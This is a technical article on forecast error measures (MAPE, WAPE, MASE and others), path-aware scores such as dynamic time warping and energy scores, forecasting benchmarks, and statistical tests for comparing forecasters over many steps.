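In MASE, a is the naive forecast's average error on past data. For one-step forecasts, that is the average absolute change from one period to the next. The table assumes a = 10. It also shows the final-step score for the example in reverse, rising from 1 to 100. Reversing the example doesn't change the window averages.

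| Measure | Window average | Final step, falling series | Final step, rising series |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 141% | 500% | 5% |
| WAPE | 12.4% | 500% | 5% |
| Symmetric MAPE | 49% | 143% | 4.9% |
| Log ratio | 0.585 | 1.79 | 0.049 |
| MASE | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only MASE gives the same score in every column, as it should for an error that is always 5 units.

### WAPE works for windows but not for single steps

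In the example, WAPE is the total error of 20 divided by the total true value of 161. Every unit of error counts equally wherever it falls in the window. WAPE is undefined only if every true value in the window is zero, which Hewamalage and colleagues say is not that rare for short windows and products that seldom sell.

The final-step score has only one true value in its denominator, so for a single series it equals APE and has the same faults. Pooling many series avoids this. *TimeRSI* (2026) defines WAPE with sums over series as well as steps, and a forecaster could restrict those sums to the last step. Suppose two series end at 1 and 1,000, with errors of 5 and 50. Their APEs of 500% and 5% average 252.5%, but the pooled WAPE is 55/1,001, or 5.5%, because the larger series dominates the sums. Kazemzadeh and Naderi also warn that averaging the WAPEs of separate series gives a different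 statistic from pooling them, and in this example the average would again be 252.5%.

For a single series, a forecaster could instead divide the final error by the average true value over the window. In the example, this gives 5/40.25, or 12.4%, the same as the score for the whole window. Because both scores then have the same denominator, they differ only if the final error differs from the average error over the window.

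### Symmetric MAPE and the log ratio

Symmetric MAPE divides each error by the average of the forecast and the true value. For non-negative data it can't exceed 200%, but small values still dominate. In the example, step 4 accounts for 72% of the window average, compared with 88% for MAPE. When the true value is zero, every positive forecast scores the maximum. A correct forecast then gives zero divided by zero, so Kazemzadeh and Naderi ask for an explicit rule for that case.

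Goodwin and Lawton argued in 1999 that symmetric MAPE is not as symmetric as its name suggests, and Hewamalage and colleagues repeat the objection. When the true value is 100, a forecast of 50 scores 67% and a forecast of 150 scores 40%, so the measure favours forecasts that are slightly too high. However, swapping the forecast and the true value changes MAPE but not symmetric MAPE. Hewamalage and colleagues add that the remaining asymmetry may suit users for whom forecasting too low is the worse mistake.

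The log ratio treats errors as factors, so forecasts of half and twice the true value both score ln 2, or 0.69. For a positive outcome, the median is the forecast with the lowest expected absolute log ratio, so this measure does not reward the false downward trend that MAPE does. However, it is infinite at zero. Some forecasting competitions avoided this by adding 1 to both values before taking logs, and then squared the differences. Adding 1 lowers the example's average log ratio from 0.585 to 0.44 and makes the result depend on the units again.

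Both measures can score either the whole window, as an average, or only the final step. The next table uses the earlier series that start at 100 and double or halve at every step, while the naive forecast stays at 100. MASE again uses a = 10.

| Measure | Missed doubling: average | Final step | Missed halving: average | Final step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 76.6% | 93.8% | 650% | 1,500% |
| WAPE | 86.7% | 93.8% | 327% | 1,500% |
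| Symmetric MAPE | 130% | 176% | 130% | 176% |
| Log ratio | 1.73 | 2.77 | 1.73 | 2.77 |
| MASE | 65 | 150 | 7.7 | 9.4 |

Symmetric MAPE and the log ratio treat a missed rise and a missed fall alike. But as symmetric MAPE approaches its limit of 200%, it compresses the late errors, so the trend error seems to level off. The log ratio grows by 0.69 at every step, which is the growth rate the forecast missed. The slope of a line fitted to the signed log ratios would therefore give the error in the growth rate.

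Hewamalage and colleagues caution that taking logs greatly reduces the impact of errors in forecasts of exponentially growing series. In the table, final-step misses of 1,500 units and 94 units have the same log ratio. This is a fault if each unit of error matters to the user, but not if the user wants to know the growth rate.

The forecast that overshoots by a constant amount has the right slope in units. But the true series falls by 99% between the first and last steps, while the forecast falls by only 94%, so the log ratio shows a trend error. Before choosing a measure, the forecaster has to decide whether "the trend" means a change in units per step or a rate of growth.

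### MASE keeps the shape of the errors

MASE divides every step's error by the same number, so it does not change how the error grows. The ratio of the window average to the final-step score is the same as in the original units. The divisor comes from past data, so zeros in the window cause no problem. MASE fails only if the past data never changed, which makes the divisor zero, and it becomes unstable if they hardly changed.

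Over long windows, a MASE of 1 is an unsafe threshold for judging whether a forecast beats the naive one, although it is often used that way. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that the one-step naive forecast used in the denominator has an easier task than a forecast many steps ahead. On a random walk, where errors grow with the square root of the number of steps, the naive forecast's own MASE would average about 3.7 over a 30-step window and reach about 5.5 at the final step. They suggest dividing by multi-step naive errors from the past data instead, though they find this complicated. Giving each step its own denominator would remove the growth in error that reveals a wrong trend, so a single multi-step denominator for the whole window is better for detecting one.

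The scaling factor a is calculated from past data, which may also differ from the data in the forecast window. If a stable series changes sharply at the forecast origin, a is too small relative to the errors that follow. Hewamalage and colleagues show a case in which a model has a MASE above 1 even though it beats the seasonal naive forecast in the test window.

### What a trend does to the scale

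Hewamalage and colleagues recommend against WAPE, which divides the average absolute error by the average of the actual values, for series with strong trends. An average error of 30 is 30% of a series that stays at 100 but 10% of one that rises from 100 to 500 and averages 300. A falling trend raises the percentage instead, and dividing by the average of past values causes similar problems. They prefer a scale that follows the series, such as a summary of nearby values in a rolling window.

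They are meant to compare errors fairly across steps and series at different levels. For detecting a wrong slope in units, a scale that follows the series has the same drawback as MAPE, because it changes the weights along the window. WAPE preserves the pattern of errors within one window.

Hewamalage and colleagues also warn against dividing by the naive forecast's errors in the test window. On a trending series these errors are large, so almost any model looks good. For example, if a series rises by 10 per step from 100, the naive forecast's errors are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. Dividing separately at each step can also make one kind of error look like its opposite.

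| Forecast | Errors in units | Errors relative to naive |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by only 5 per step | 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Always 6 too low | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.15, 0.12 |

The trend error now looks constant, and the level error seems to shrink. The value of 0.5 correctly shows that the forecast missed half the rise, but readers can interpret it that way only if they know that the naive forecast missed all of it.

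MASE largely avoids the problem with small values because it divides the error at every step by the same number, the average size of past changes in the series. Hewamalage and colleagues consider it suitable for trending series because those past changes already include the trend.

### Objections to averaging MASE

Davydenko and Fildes accept that MASE solves some problems of percentage errors but object to how it averages errors across series. Suppose a method halves the naive forecast's error on one series and doubles it on another. They regard these results as equal and opposite, but the average of 0.5 and 2 is 1.25, so the naive forecast looks better. They also found that a few series with very small denominators can dominate the average, especially when the series are short.

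They recommend dividing each method's mean absolute error by a benchmark's error over the same test periods, and taking the geometric mean of these ratios. The geometric mean of 0.5 and 2 is 1. The choice of measure mattered for their 412 series of sales forecasts:

| Measure | Software forecast | After expert adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 47.9% | 56.9% |
| Median APE | 25.0% | 20.0% |
| Mean error divided by series mean | 0.36 | 0.37 |
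| MASE | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Geometric mean of relative errors | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The adjustments made the forecasts worse according to MAPE and better according to MASE. For upward adjustments alone, MASE was 0.97 before and after the adjustments, while the geometric mean showed a 4% improvement. All the forecasts were one-step, so the differences come entirely from the error measure and the averaging, not from the choice of steps.

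The arithmetic mean is appropriate if the harm from an error is proportional to its scaled size. The method in the first example reduces the error by half a unit on one series and increases it by a whole unit on the other, so 1.25 is then the right answer. With the geometric mean, an almost perfect result on one series can outweigh bad results on all the others, as Hewamalage and colleagues describe.

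Davydenko and Fildes's measure also suits the final-step score less well than the window average. With a single origin, each series has only one final error, and they acknowledge that the measure then loses its link to the mean absolute error. They consider the distortion usually negligible with more than five forecasts per series. A final-step score that uses this measure therefore needs at least six origins per series, whereas a long window average may need only one.

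### What current benchmarks use

Most benchmarks for general-purpose forecasting models now use MASE. *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) originally scored single-value forecasts by MAPE and whole forecast distributions by the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), dividing each by the seasonal naive forecast's score. On data from web and cloud services, the TimesFM model's MAPE was 2.37 times that of the seasonal naive forecast, but its CRPS was 2% lower.

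Part of this gap may come from small true values. *Morpheus-2.0* (2026) explains that GIFT-Eval divides its version of CRPS by the sum of the absolute true values, as WAPE does. But CRPS also scores the forecast's uncertainty, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the denominator.

Salesforce's *GIFT-Eval* leaderboard has since replaced MAPE with MASE. Its code history records the "change to MASE and geometric mean" but gives no reason. *GIFT-Eval-CTX* (2026), a related benchmark that also gives models background information, describes the calculation. It averages MASE over the forecasts in each group of tasks, divides that average by the seasonal naive forecast's, and takes the geometric mean of these ratios over the groups. This partly addresses Davydenko and Fildes's objection, although the averages within each group are still arithmetic.

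Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) chose MASE for the 100 tasks in *fev-bench* because it has no units, balances series of different sizes, handles trends well and still works when the window contains zeros. They checked that no task had a MASE denominator close to zero, and they report WAPE in a supplement. To stop extreme results from dominating, they limit each model's error relative to the seasonal naive forecast to between 0.01 and 100 before taking the geometric mean.

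Some collections fail this check. *This Time is Different* (2025) introduces BOOM, a benchmark whose series are often constant apart from occasional spikes. Like GIFT-Eval, BOOM uses MASE and CRPS, but it needs a modified geometric mean and scores the most extreme series separately. *Timestral* (2026) presents a new forecasting model and reports MASE on the GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME benchmarks.

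A forecast that misses the trend can still get a good MASE in these benchmarks. GIFT-Eval-CTX and fev-bench average the error over the whole window and divide it by the average absolute difference between past values one season apart. Suppose a monthly series rises steadily by 10 per month. The seasonal naive forecast repeats last year's values, so it is 120 too low in every month of the next year. The plain naive forecast, which predicts no trend, has errors that grow from 10 to 120 and average 65. Its MASE is 0.54, apparently a 46% improvement on the seasonal naive baseline. If only the final step is scored, its MASE is 1, the same as the baseline's.

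## Which scores judge the path as a whole?

The scaling in MASE preserves the pattern of errors along a window, but averaging over the window discards it, because the average is the same whatever order the errors come in. A path-aware score depends on how the values at different steps relate to each other. Such scores exist for forecasts of a single path and for forecasts made up of many possible paths.

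### What makes a score path-aware

A model's forecasts can be arranged in a table with a row for each forecast origin and a column for each step. Albini and colleagues classify statistics by which rearrangements of this table can change them. Each true value moves with its forecast, so the individual errors stay the same. A statistic is horizon-aware if it can change when entries move anywhere in the table. It is trajectory-aware, or path-aware, if it can change even when entries move only within their own columns.

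The window average is neither horizon-aware nor path-aware. The final-step score is horizon-aware, because it changes if a different column comes last, but it is not path-aware. In the next example, the true value is always 100.

| Model | From origin 1 | From origin 2 | Window average | Final step | Average error in the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 104, 104 | 96, 96 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
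| Second | 104, 96 | 96, 104 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The two models make the same forecasts at each step but pair them differently. The first correctly predicts no change from either origin, while the second predicts a fall of 8 from the first origin and a rise of 8 from the second. Their scores differ only in the last column, which compares the predicted change with the actual change.

The average slope of the signed errors over many origins helps reveal a persistent trend error. It is horizon-aware but not path-aware, because it depends only on the average signed error at each step, and it is 0 for both models here. The average of the squared slopes is path-aware. It is 0 for the first model and 64 for the second.

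### Equally accurate models with different paths

Albini and colleagues call it "temporal predictive multiplicity" when models of nearly equal accuracy predict different paths. They measure it by comparing pairs of forecasts in seven ways, including direction, shape and timing. Direction is the share of step-to-step changes where the two forecasts differ in direction. Shape is (1 − r)/2, where r is the correlation between the two paths, so it is 0% for perfectly correlated paths and 100% for mirror images. Timing is the shift that best aligns the paths, as a share of the largest shift allowed, about half the window.

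The table gives averages over the 11 data sets for the nearly tied models. The first column of figures uses the pair that differs most at each origin, and the second uses the single pair that differs most on average.

| Difference | Most different pair at each origin | Most different fixed pair |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | 84% | 57% |
| Shape | 86% | 52% |
| Timing | 95% | 53% |

A shape difference of 86% corresponds to a correlation of about −0.7, so one path tends to rise where the other falls.

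These figures are extremes, and they grow with the number of models. For American petrol consumption, 436 models forecast four weeks. That window contains three changes and only eight possible patterns of rises and falls, so it is not surprising that some pair of models disagreed on all three. The researchers also report the largest of three results (for forecasts, errors and successive revisions of a forecast), which raises the figures further.

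The share of models in the minority is a better guide to ordinary disagreement. At an average step, 20% of models predicted a move against the majority. The earliest and latest predicted peaks were, on average, 57% of the window apart. In one 24-hour forecast of electricity demand in Queensland, 165 of 332 models put the peak in the evening and 167 put it the next morning. A grid operator who chose among them by average error would have had little basis for deciding when to have extra power ready.

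As with direction, the size of the gap between two forecasts was only weakly related to their difference in timing, with an average rank correlation between 0.10 and 0.27. The average correlation with their difference in shape was higher, between 0.16 and 0.47. Adjusting each step's gap for how hard that step was to forecast hardly changed these correlations, so a better weighting of the steps would not have revealed the differences in timing or shape.

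### Directions and step-to-step changes

The simplest path-aware score for a single forecast is directional accuracy, the share of changes whose direction the forecast got right. Gani, He and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Time-Series Models Meet Volatility*, use it for electricity prices. For one window, their formula is

$$\text{directional accuracy}=\frac{1}{H-1}\sum_{h=2}^{H}\mathbf 1\!\left[\operatorname{sign}(\hat y_h-\hat y_{h-1})=\operatorname{sign}(y_h-y_{h-1})\right]$$

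The indicator **1**[·] is 1 if the two signs agree and 0 otherwise. The earlier crossing forecast, which fell while the series rose, scores 0% despite its perfect final-step score. If the formula also included the change from the origin to step 1, the forecast would score 20%, because it began with a jump upward. A report should therefore state whether the first change starts at the origin or at step 1.

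A forecast can have perfect directional accuracy and still be useless. Suppose the true values are again 104, 108, 112, 116 and 120, and the forecast is 201, 202, 203, 204 and 205. Both rise at every step, so directional accuracy is 100%, but the average error is 91 units and the forecast rises at only a quarter of the true rate. The correlation between the two paths is also 1, because both are straight rising lines.

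Comparing the sizes of the predicted and actual changes detects the wrong slope. The error in each predicted change is e<sub>h</sub> − e<sub>h−1</sub>, which is −3 at every step in this example. A constant level error cancels out, so this score needs a measure of level alongside it.

Short-term noise weakens both scores as tests of a trend. Suppose a series rises by 1 unit per step, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 5. The noise in a single change has a standard deviation of about 7, so the series goes up at only 56% of steps. Even a forecaster who knew the trend exactly would have a directional accuracy of 56%. But the series is almost always higher at step 30 than at step 1.

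Fitting a line to the signed errors reveals a wrong slope much more clearly than step-to-step scores do with the same data. If the forecast's slope is wrong by 0.5 units per step, the typical error in a step-to-step change increases only from 7.07 to 7.09 units. Over 30 steps, the fitted line's slope has a standard error of about 0.11 units per step, so an error of 0.5 is easy to detect. Step-to-step scores are better suited to a user who acts on each movement, such as a trader or a battery operator.

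Gani and colleagues tested nine neural networks on half-hourly prices in five Australian regions. In Victoria, for forecasts of the next 24 hours, TimeXer had the lowest average absolute error but ranked eighth in directional accuracy. TimesNet ranked first in directional accuracy but sixth in average error. However, the two networks' directional accuracy differed by only about three percentage points, with 63.3% for TimesNet and 60.4% for TimeXer.

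In Queensland, directional accuracy often exceeded 70% during hours when prices kept moving the same way and was lowest when they reversed frequently. Much of the score may therefore come from the regular daily cycle. The results table does not include the directional accuracy of a forecast that simply repeats last week's prices, which would show how much the networks added.

### A peak that arrives one step late

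Timing errors cause a different problem. Suppose sales are 100 per day except for one day at 160. One forecast puts the peak a day late, another has no peak, and a third has a peak that lasts three days.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 100 | 100 | 160 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Late peak | 100 | 100 | 100 | 160 | 100 | 100 |
| Flat | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
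| Long peak | 100 | 160 | 160 | 160 | 100 | 100 |

The average error counts the late forecast's mistake twice, once for missing the real peak and once for predicting a false one, so it is double that of the flat forecast, which has no peak. Directional accuracy also favours the flat forecast, so a score can depend on the whole path and still penalise a short delay heavily.

| Score | Late peak | Flat | Long peak |
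|---|---|---|---|
| Window average, in units | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Final step, in units | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Directional accuracy | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| Average error in the changes | 48 | 24 | 48 |
| Dynamic time warping | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Error in total sales | 0 | 60 | 120 |

Dynamic time warping allows for delays by stretching the time axis before it compares the paths. It matches each true value to one or more forecast values, keeping both sequences in order and pairing their first values and their last values. Among all such matchings, it finds the one with the smallest total error. The calculation builds up from shorter stretches of the two paths:

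$$D(i,j)=|y_i-\hat y_j|+\min\{D(i-1,j),\;D(i,j-1),\;D(i-1,j-1)\}$$

D(i, j) is the smallest total difference when matching the first i true values to the first j forecasts, and D(H, H) is the final result. The late peak can match the real one exactly, so its total difference is zero. The flat forecast has no value that matches 160, so its total difference is 60.

The long peak also adds nothing to the score, because all three forecasts of 160 can match the same true value. A shop that relied on this score could therefore buy 120 units too many. The score would also be zero if the single peak came two days late. This is harmless if the user only needs to know that a peak is coming, but not if staff must be there on the right day.

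One remedy is to penalise the delay separately. DILATE, a training loss for neural networks that Le Guen and Thome introduced in 2019, adds two terms. The shape term is a smooth version of dynamic time warping, and the time term grows as the best matching moves away from pairing each step with itself. A weight α between 0 and 1 sets the balance:

$$\text{DILATE}=\alpha\cdot\text{shape}+(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{time}$$

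The user must still decide how much error in shape is equivalent to one step of delay, and α obscures that decision by reducing it to a single number. One could instead use Albini and colleagues' timing measure to report the best-aligning shift separately from the ordinary error.

Ngo, Chamli and colleagues (2026), in *Overlay dx*, object that dynamic time warping takes a lot of computation and is hard to interpret. They propose counting the forecasts that fall within a band around the true values, repeating the count for narrower bands, and using the area under the resulting curve as the score. The curve is easier to explain to a manager. They also criticise traditional measures for ignoring timing, but their own score counts each step separately, so it is not path-aware.

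### Why correct distributions at each step are not enough

Uncertain timing also limits what any single path can show. Suppose the peak is equally likely to come on day 3 or day 4. Forecasting the mean at each step, which is 130 on both days, gives the lowest expected mean squared error, at 300, against 600 for a flat forecast or a guess at either day. Yet sales will never follow this path. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) explains that a line of means or medians is typically smoother than anything that actually happens, and that this is not a mistake. A score that penalises a smooth single forecast for lacking realistic fluctuations can therefore penalise the correct mean.

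A forecaster can express this uncertainty with many possible paths, half with the peak on day 3 and half on day 4. Many forecasting models instead give a separate distribution for each step. Even if all those distributions are correct, they don't determine the answers to questions about several steps together.

Suppose a river has a 10% chance of being above its flood level on each of the next ten days. The chance of at least one flood depends on how the river's levels on different days are related.

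| Relation between the days | Chance of a flood within ten days |
|---|---|
| All ten days flood or none does | 10% |
| The days are independent | 65% |
| Exactly one day floods | 100% |

If each of ten independent steps has a 10% chance of being above the threshold, the chance of being above it at least once is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. In general, if p<sub>h</sub> is the chance of being above the threshold at step h, the chance of being above it at some point in the window can be anywhere between the largest p<sub>h</sub> and the sum of them all, capped at 100%. Perez-Diaz and colleagues prove that the distributions at each step do not determine such probabilities, because infinitely many combinations of paths share the same distributions.

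High values usually follow high values, so assuming independence tends to exaggerate the chance of at least one flood and understate how long floods last. It can also misstate the uncertainty in totals. If daily sales have a standard deviation of 10 units, the standard deviation of a week's total is 26 if the days are independent and 70 if they all move together. A shop deciding how much spare stock to keep for the week needs to know which figure is closer to the truth.

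### Energy and variogram scores

The energy score compares a set of forecast paths with the path that occurred, y. Let X and X′ be two independent draws from the forecast paths, and let ‖·‖ be the straight-line distance with one coordinate per step.

$$\text{ES}=\mathbb E\lVert X-y\rVert-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\lVert X-X'\rVert$$

The first term of the energy score is the average distance from the forecast paths to the true one. The second rewards spread among the paths, so that a forecaster whose paths reflect real uncertainty does not lose to one who bunches them together. With one step, the formula becomes the CRPS. For an ordinary forecast with a single path, the second term is zero and the score is √H times the root mean square error, so it adds no information about shape.

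The energy score on differences uses the same formula after replacing each path by its first value and its step-to-step changes. The variogram score compares the typical gap between every pair of steps:

$$\text{VS}=\frac{2}{H(H-1)}\sum_{s<t}\left(|y_s-y_t|^{1/2}-\mathbb E|X_s-X_t|^{1/2}\right)^2$$

For example, suppose sales on each of two days are equally likely to be 90 or 110, and turn out to be 110 on both. Three forecasts have the correct distribution for each day but combine the days differently.

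| Forecast | CRPS at each step | Energy | Energy on differences | Variogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both days high or both low | 5 | 7.1 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Days independent | 5 | 8.5 | 7.0 | 5 |
| One day high, the other low | 5 | 12.9 | 13.0 | 20 |

CRPS does not distinguish between the forecasts, while the other three scores all rank them in the same order. A single outcome is weak evidence, since sales of 110 and then 90 would have favoured the last forecast. Over many outcomes, the true joint distribution of sales across the days has the lowest expected energy score.

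The variogram score ignores the level, because adding 50 to every value in the forecast paths leaves the gaps between steps unchanged. Reordering the steps in the same way in the true path and all the forecast paths changes neither this score nor the plain energy score. Both measure which values occur together, but not whether the path moves smoothly from one step to the next. The energy score on differences does depend on the order of the steps.

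### Results on 94 tasks

*PathFM* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines these scores in a benchmark called fps-bench (Forecast Path Score Bench). It uses 94 of the 100 fev-bench tasks, leaving out the six whose missing values prevent some of the calculations. The benchmark includes the energy score, the energy score on differences and the variogram score, and it also applies CRPS to the path's total, its maximum and the first time it crosses a threshold. The threshold is the highest value in a recent stretch of history no longer than the window.

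As in fev-bench, the researchers take the geometric mean of a model's results relative to the seasonal naive forecast. They subtract it from 1, so a score of zero matches the baseline and higher is better. Each forecast consists of 32 paths.

The benchmark's designers also built PathFM, a neural network that generates complete paths. Its larger version ranked first, just ahead of TimesFM-3. Chronos-2 and Toto-1.0 are also general-purpose forecasting networks.

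| Model | Overall | Energy | Energy on differences | Variogram | Total | Maximum | First crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathFM | 0.546 | 0.500 | 0.460 | 0.631 | 0.548 | 0.523 | 0.592 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.545 | 0.506 | 0.457 | 0.617 | 0.559 | 0.486 | 0.617 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.527 | 0.493 | 0.446 | 0.608 | 0.538 | 0.472 | 0.586 |
| Toto-1.0 | 0.246 | 0.263 | −0.149 | 0.382 | 0.404 | −0.137 | 0.483 |

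The difference between the first two is not statistically significant, and each leads on three of the six scores. Toto-1.0 generates its own paths but did worse than the seasonal naive forecast on step-to-step changes and on the maximum, so a model that generates paths does not necessarily generate realistic ones.

TimesFM-3 and Chronos-2 give only a separate distribution for each step, so Yao and colleagues had to join these into paths. The best method they tried uses past data to estimate how closely each value follows the one before it. TimesFM-3 scored 0.545 with this method but only 0.492 with independent steps. The method of joining the steps affected the score far more than the choice between the two leading models.

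The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers kept all 128 values PathFM had generated at each step and changed only which values belonged to the same path. Any score that treats the steps separately would be identical for all three versions of the forecasts.

| How the values form paths | Overall score |
|---|---|
| PathFM's own paths | 0.552 |
| Links estimated from past data | 0.532 |
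| Independent steps | 0.467 |

Making the steps independent raised the average loss relative to the baseline by 19%. The simple links from past data recovered about three-quarters of the difference, but worked less well with little history. When both models could use only the last 64 observations, PathFM's lead over TimesFM-3 grew to 0.03 and was statistically significant.

### Do leaderboards reward the wrong forecasts?

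Most research on long windows still ranks models by average error alone. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto argue that this has changed researchers' goals. In their account, Informer established standard data sets and window lengths in 2021, and small reductions in average error on these tests then became the goal. They fear that researchers increasingly adapt models to these tests instead of learning how to forecast trends, seasons and sudden changes.

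Their example table shows how small the differences between methods can be. On one standard data set with a 96-step window, three methods from 2025 have mean squared errors of 0.311, 0.312 and 0.312. The method with the lowest squared error has the highest absolute error of the three, so the top-ranked method depends on which of these two ordinary averages is used.

Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto would judge forecasts by whether they preserve the trend and whether they help with the decision at hand. They suggest measuring the strength of the trend and seasonality in the forecasts themselves, but they don't specify how to combine the results.

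The experiments by Albini and colleagues support part of this criticism, since models with nearly equal average errors can predict very different paths. But models with lower average error do not necessarily predict worse paths. Yao and colleagues compare nine models on both kinds of score. The same four models lead both rankings and the same model comes last, with a rank correlation of 0.88. Some agreement is to be expected, because path scores also reward accuracy at each step, and the researchers gave each model without its own paths the best joining method they had tested. Even so, a user who ranked these models by step-by-step accuracy would have ended up with an order close to the path ranking.

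With a simple score, a shop can also compare an average error of 6.4 units with the cost of spare stock, which it can't do with an fps-bench score of 0.546. Yao and colleagues themselves acknowledge that step-by-step scores are popular because they are easy to interpret and suit common decisions such as planning stock.

Path scores also involve more choices, which can change which model ranks first when the scores are close. With 32 ordinary random paths, TimesFM-3 led PathFM by 0.003. When the researchers spread the random draws more evenly, PathFM led by 0.001. Directional accuracy needs a rule for flat forecasts. If no change counts as a third direction, as it does for Albini and colleagues, the naive forecast, which always predicts no change, scores close to zero on any series that rarely repeats a value exactly.

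Some path scores also exaggerate differences that few users would care about. Forecasts of 100, 101, 100, 101 and of 101, 100, 101, 100 are never more than one unit apart, but they always move in opposite directions. Comparing the fitted slopes of the true values and the forecasts avoids this problem, and it requires reporting only two numbers alongside the window average.

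## How much evidence does a comparison over many steps need?

Comparing the fitted slope of the forecast with that of the true values takes only two numbers, but both depend partly on chance, and a single origin gives no reliable way to tell how much. With one origin, the final-step score is a single noisy observation, and the H errors in the window usually contain far less information than H independent errors would.

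### One origin gives one final error

Suppose two forecasters make independent, normally distributed errors centred on zero, and one forecaster's errors are typically 20% larger. At a single final step, the worse forecaster still comes closer to the true value 44% of the time. Even if its errors were typically twice as large, it would come closer 30% of the time. With absolute errors averaged over 12 independent steps, the forecaster with 20% larger errors would have the lower average only about 28% of the time.

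Estimates of a wrong slope are just as uncertain. Suppose the slope error starts from zero at the origin and adds b at every step, so that e<sub>h</sub> = bh + u<sub>h</sub>, where the noise u<sub>h</sub> is independent between steps and has standard deviation σ. The slope error can be estimated from the last step alone or from all steps:

$$\hat b_{\text{last}}=\frac{e_H}{H},\quad \text{standard error}=\frac{\sigma}{H}\qquad\qquad \hat b_{\text{all}}=\frac{\sum_h h\,e_h}{\sum_h h^2},\quad \text{standard error}=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sum_h h^2}}$$

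For H = 12, the standard error is 0.083σ using only the last step and 0.039σ using all 12. Using all 12 steps is as precise as averaging last-step estimates from about 4.5 independent origins. The gain is less than twelvefold because the early steps contain little information about the slope.

This gain also depends on knowing that the slope error starts from zero. If the forecast may also have a level error, the fitted line needs an intercept, and the standard error from all 12 steps rises to 0.084σ.

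### Correlated errors and overlapping windows

Forecast errors are rarely independent from one step to the next. If they accumulate as a random walk with shocks of standard deviation s, estimating the slope error b from the last step alone gives a standard error of 0.289s, while fitting a line through zero to all 12 steps gives a slightly larger 0.310s. Each change in the error equals b plus a new shock, so the best estimate of b is the average of the 12 changes. That average equals e<sub>12</sub>/12, so the earlier errors add no further information about b.

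Correlation also limits how much precision the window average gains from more steps. If the errors at any two steps have a correlation of 0.5, the average signed error over 12 steps is only as precise as an average of 1.8 independent errors, and lengthening the window can never make it as precise as an average of two.

More forecast origins provide more evidence, but they add less when their windows overlap. If origins are one step apart, two successive 12-step windows of a random walk share 11 of their 12 shocks. For the naive forecast, 120 such origins estimate the average signed error at the final step about as precisely as 10 independent origins would. For the average squared error, they are equivalent to about 15 independent origins if the shocks are normally distributed. The three year-long windows in the used-electronics study also overlapped heavily.

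*Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (Krüger and Plett, 2024) describes the same dependence in forecasts of annual economic growth. In its model, two forecast errors are typically dependent if the periods from each forecast date to the end of its target year overlap, and independent if they don't.

### Testing the difference at one step

The Diebold–Mariano test, published in 1995, asks whether the difference between two forecasters at one step is larger than chance would explain. Let L be the loss, such as the squared or absolute error. For each origin k, subtract forecaster B's loss from forecaster A's, so that a positive difference favours B:

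$$d_{k,h}=L^{A}_{k,h}-L^{B}_{k,h}\qquad\qquad t_h=\frac{\sqrt K\;\bar d_h}{\hat\omega_h}$$

Here K is the number of origins, d̄<sub>h</sub> is the average difference at step h, and ω̂<sub>h</sub> measures its variability, allowing for correlation between origins. If the forecasters are equally accurate, t<sub>h</sub> approximately follows a standard normal distribution in large samples, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

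Suppose the average difference over 100 origins is 0.5 and the standard deviation of the differences is 2. If the origins are independent, the standard error is 0.2 and t is 2.5, which is significant. If overlapping windows make the variance of the average four times as large, t falls to 1.25. As Krüger and Plett explain, Diebold and Mariano suggested allowing for correlation between differences up to h − 1 origins apart, because the errors of optimal h-step forecasts can be correlated over that distance.

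Running this test at every step makes a false positive more likely. With 12 independent tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one is 46%. Correlation between steps usually lowers this figure, but a researcher who reports only the favourable steps can still make equal forecasters look different. The Bonferroni correction limits false positives by dividing the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.4% for 12 steps. It is often stricter than necessary when the tests are correlated.

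In an example from *Multi-Horizon Forecast Comparison*, Quaedvlieg (2019) compares two ways of forecasting the earnings of American production workers. Direct forecasts use a separate model for each step, while iterated forecasts predict one month and feed the result back in to predict the next. Direct forecasts were more accurate at most steps from 2 to 24, but only six of the 23 differences were significant, and iterated forecasts were more accurate at six of the other 17.

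### Better at every step, or better on average

Quaedvlieg proposes testing all the steps together and defines two kinds of superiority. Let μ<sub>h</sub> be the expected value of the loss difference at step h. Forecaster B has uniform superiority if it is better at every step, and average superiority if it is better on a weighted mean:

$$\text{uniform: }\min_h \mu_h>0\qquad\qquad \text{average: }\sum_{h=1}^{H}w_h\,\mu_h>0,\quad \sum_h w_h=1$$

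Average superiority allows gains at some steps to offset losses at others, so the user must decide how much each step matters. With equal weights, the test compares average scores over the window. With all the weight on step H, it compares final-step scores and is the ordinary Diebold–Mariano test. Uniform superiority implies average superiority for any nonnegative weights, but not vice versa.

The two test statistics are

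$$t_{\text{uniform}}=\min_h\frac{\sqrt K\;\bar d_h}{\hat\omega_h}\qquad\qquad t_{\text{average}}=\frac{\sqrt K\;\sum_h w_h\bar d_h}{\hat\zeta}$$

where ζ̂ measures the variability of the weighted average difference. The uniform test uses the smallest of the single-step statistics, so the usual one-sided threshold of 1.645 would be too high. If two forecasters were equally accurate at 12 independent steps, the smallest statistic would exceed −0.77 in 5% of samples. The threshold can therefore be negative, and a forecaster can pass the test despite having been slightly worse at some steps in the sample.

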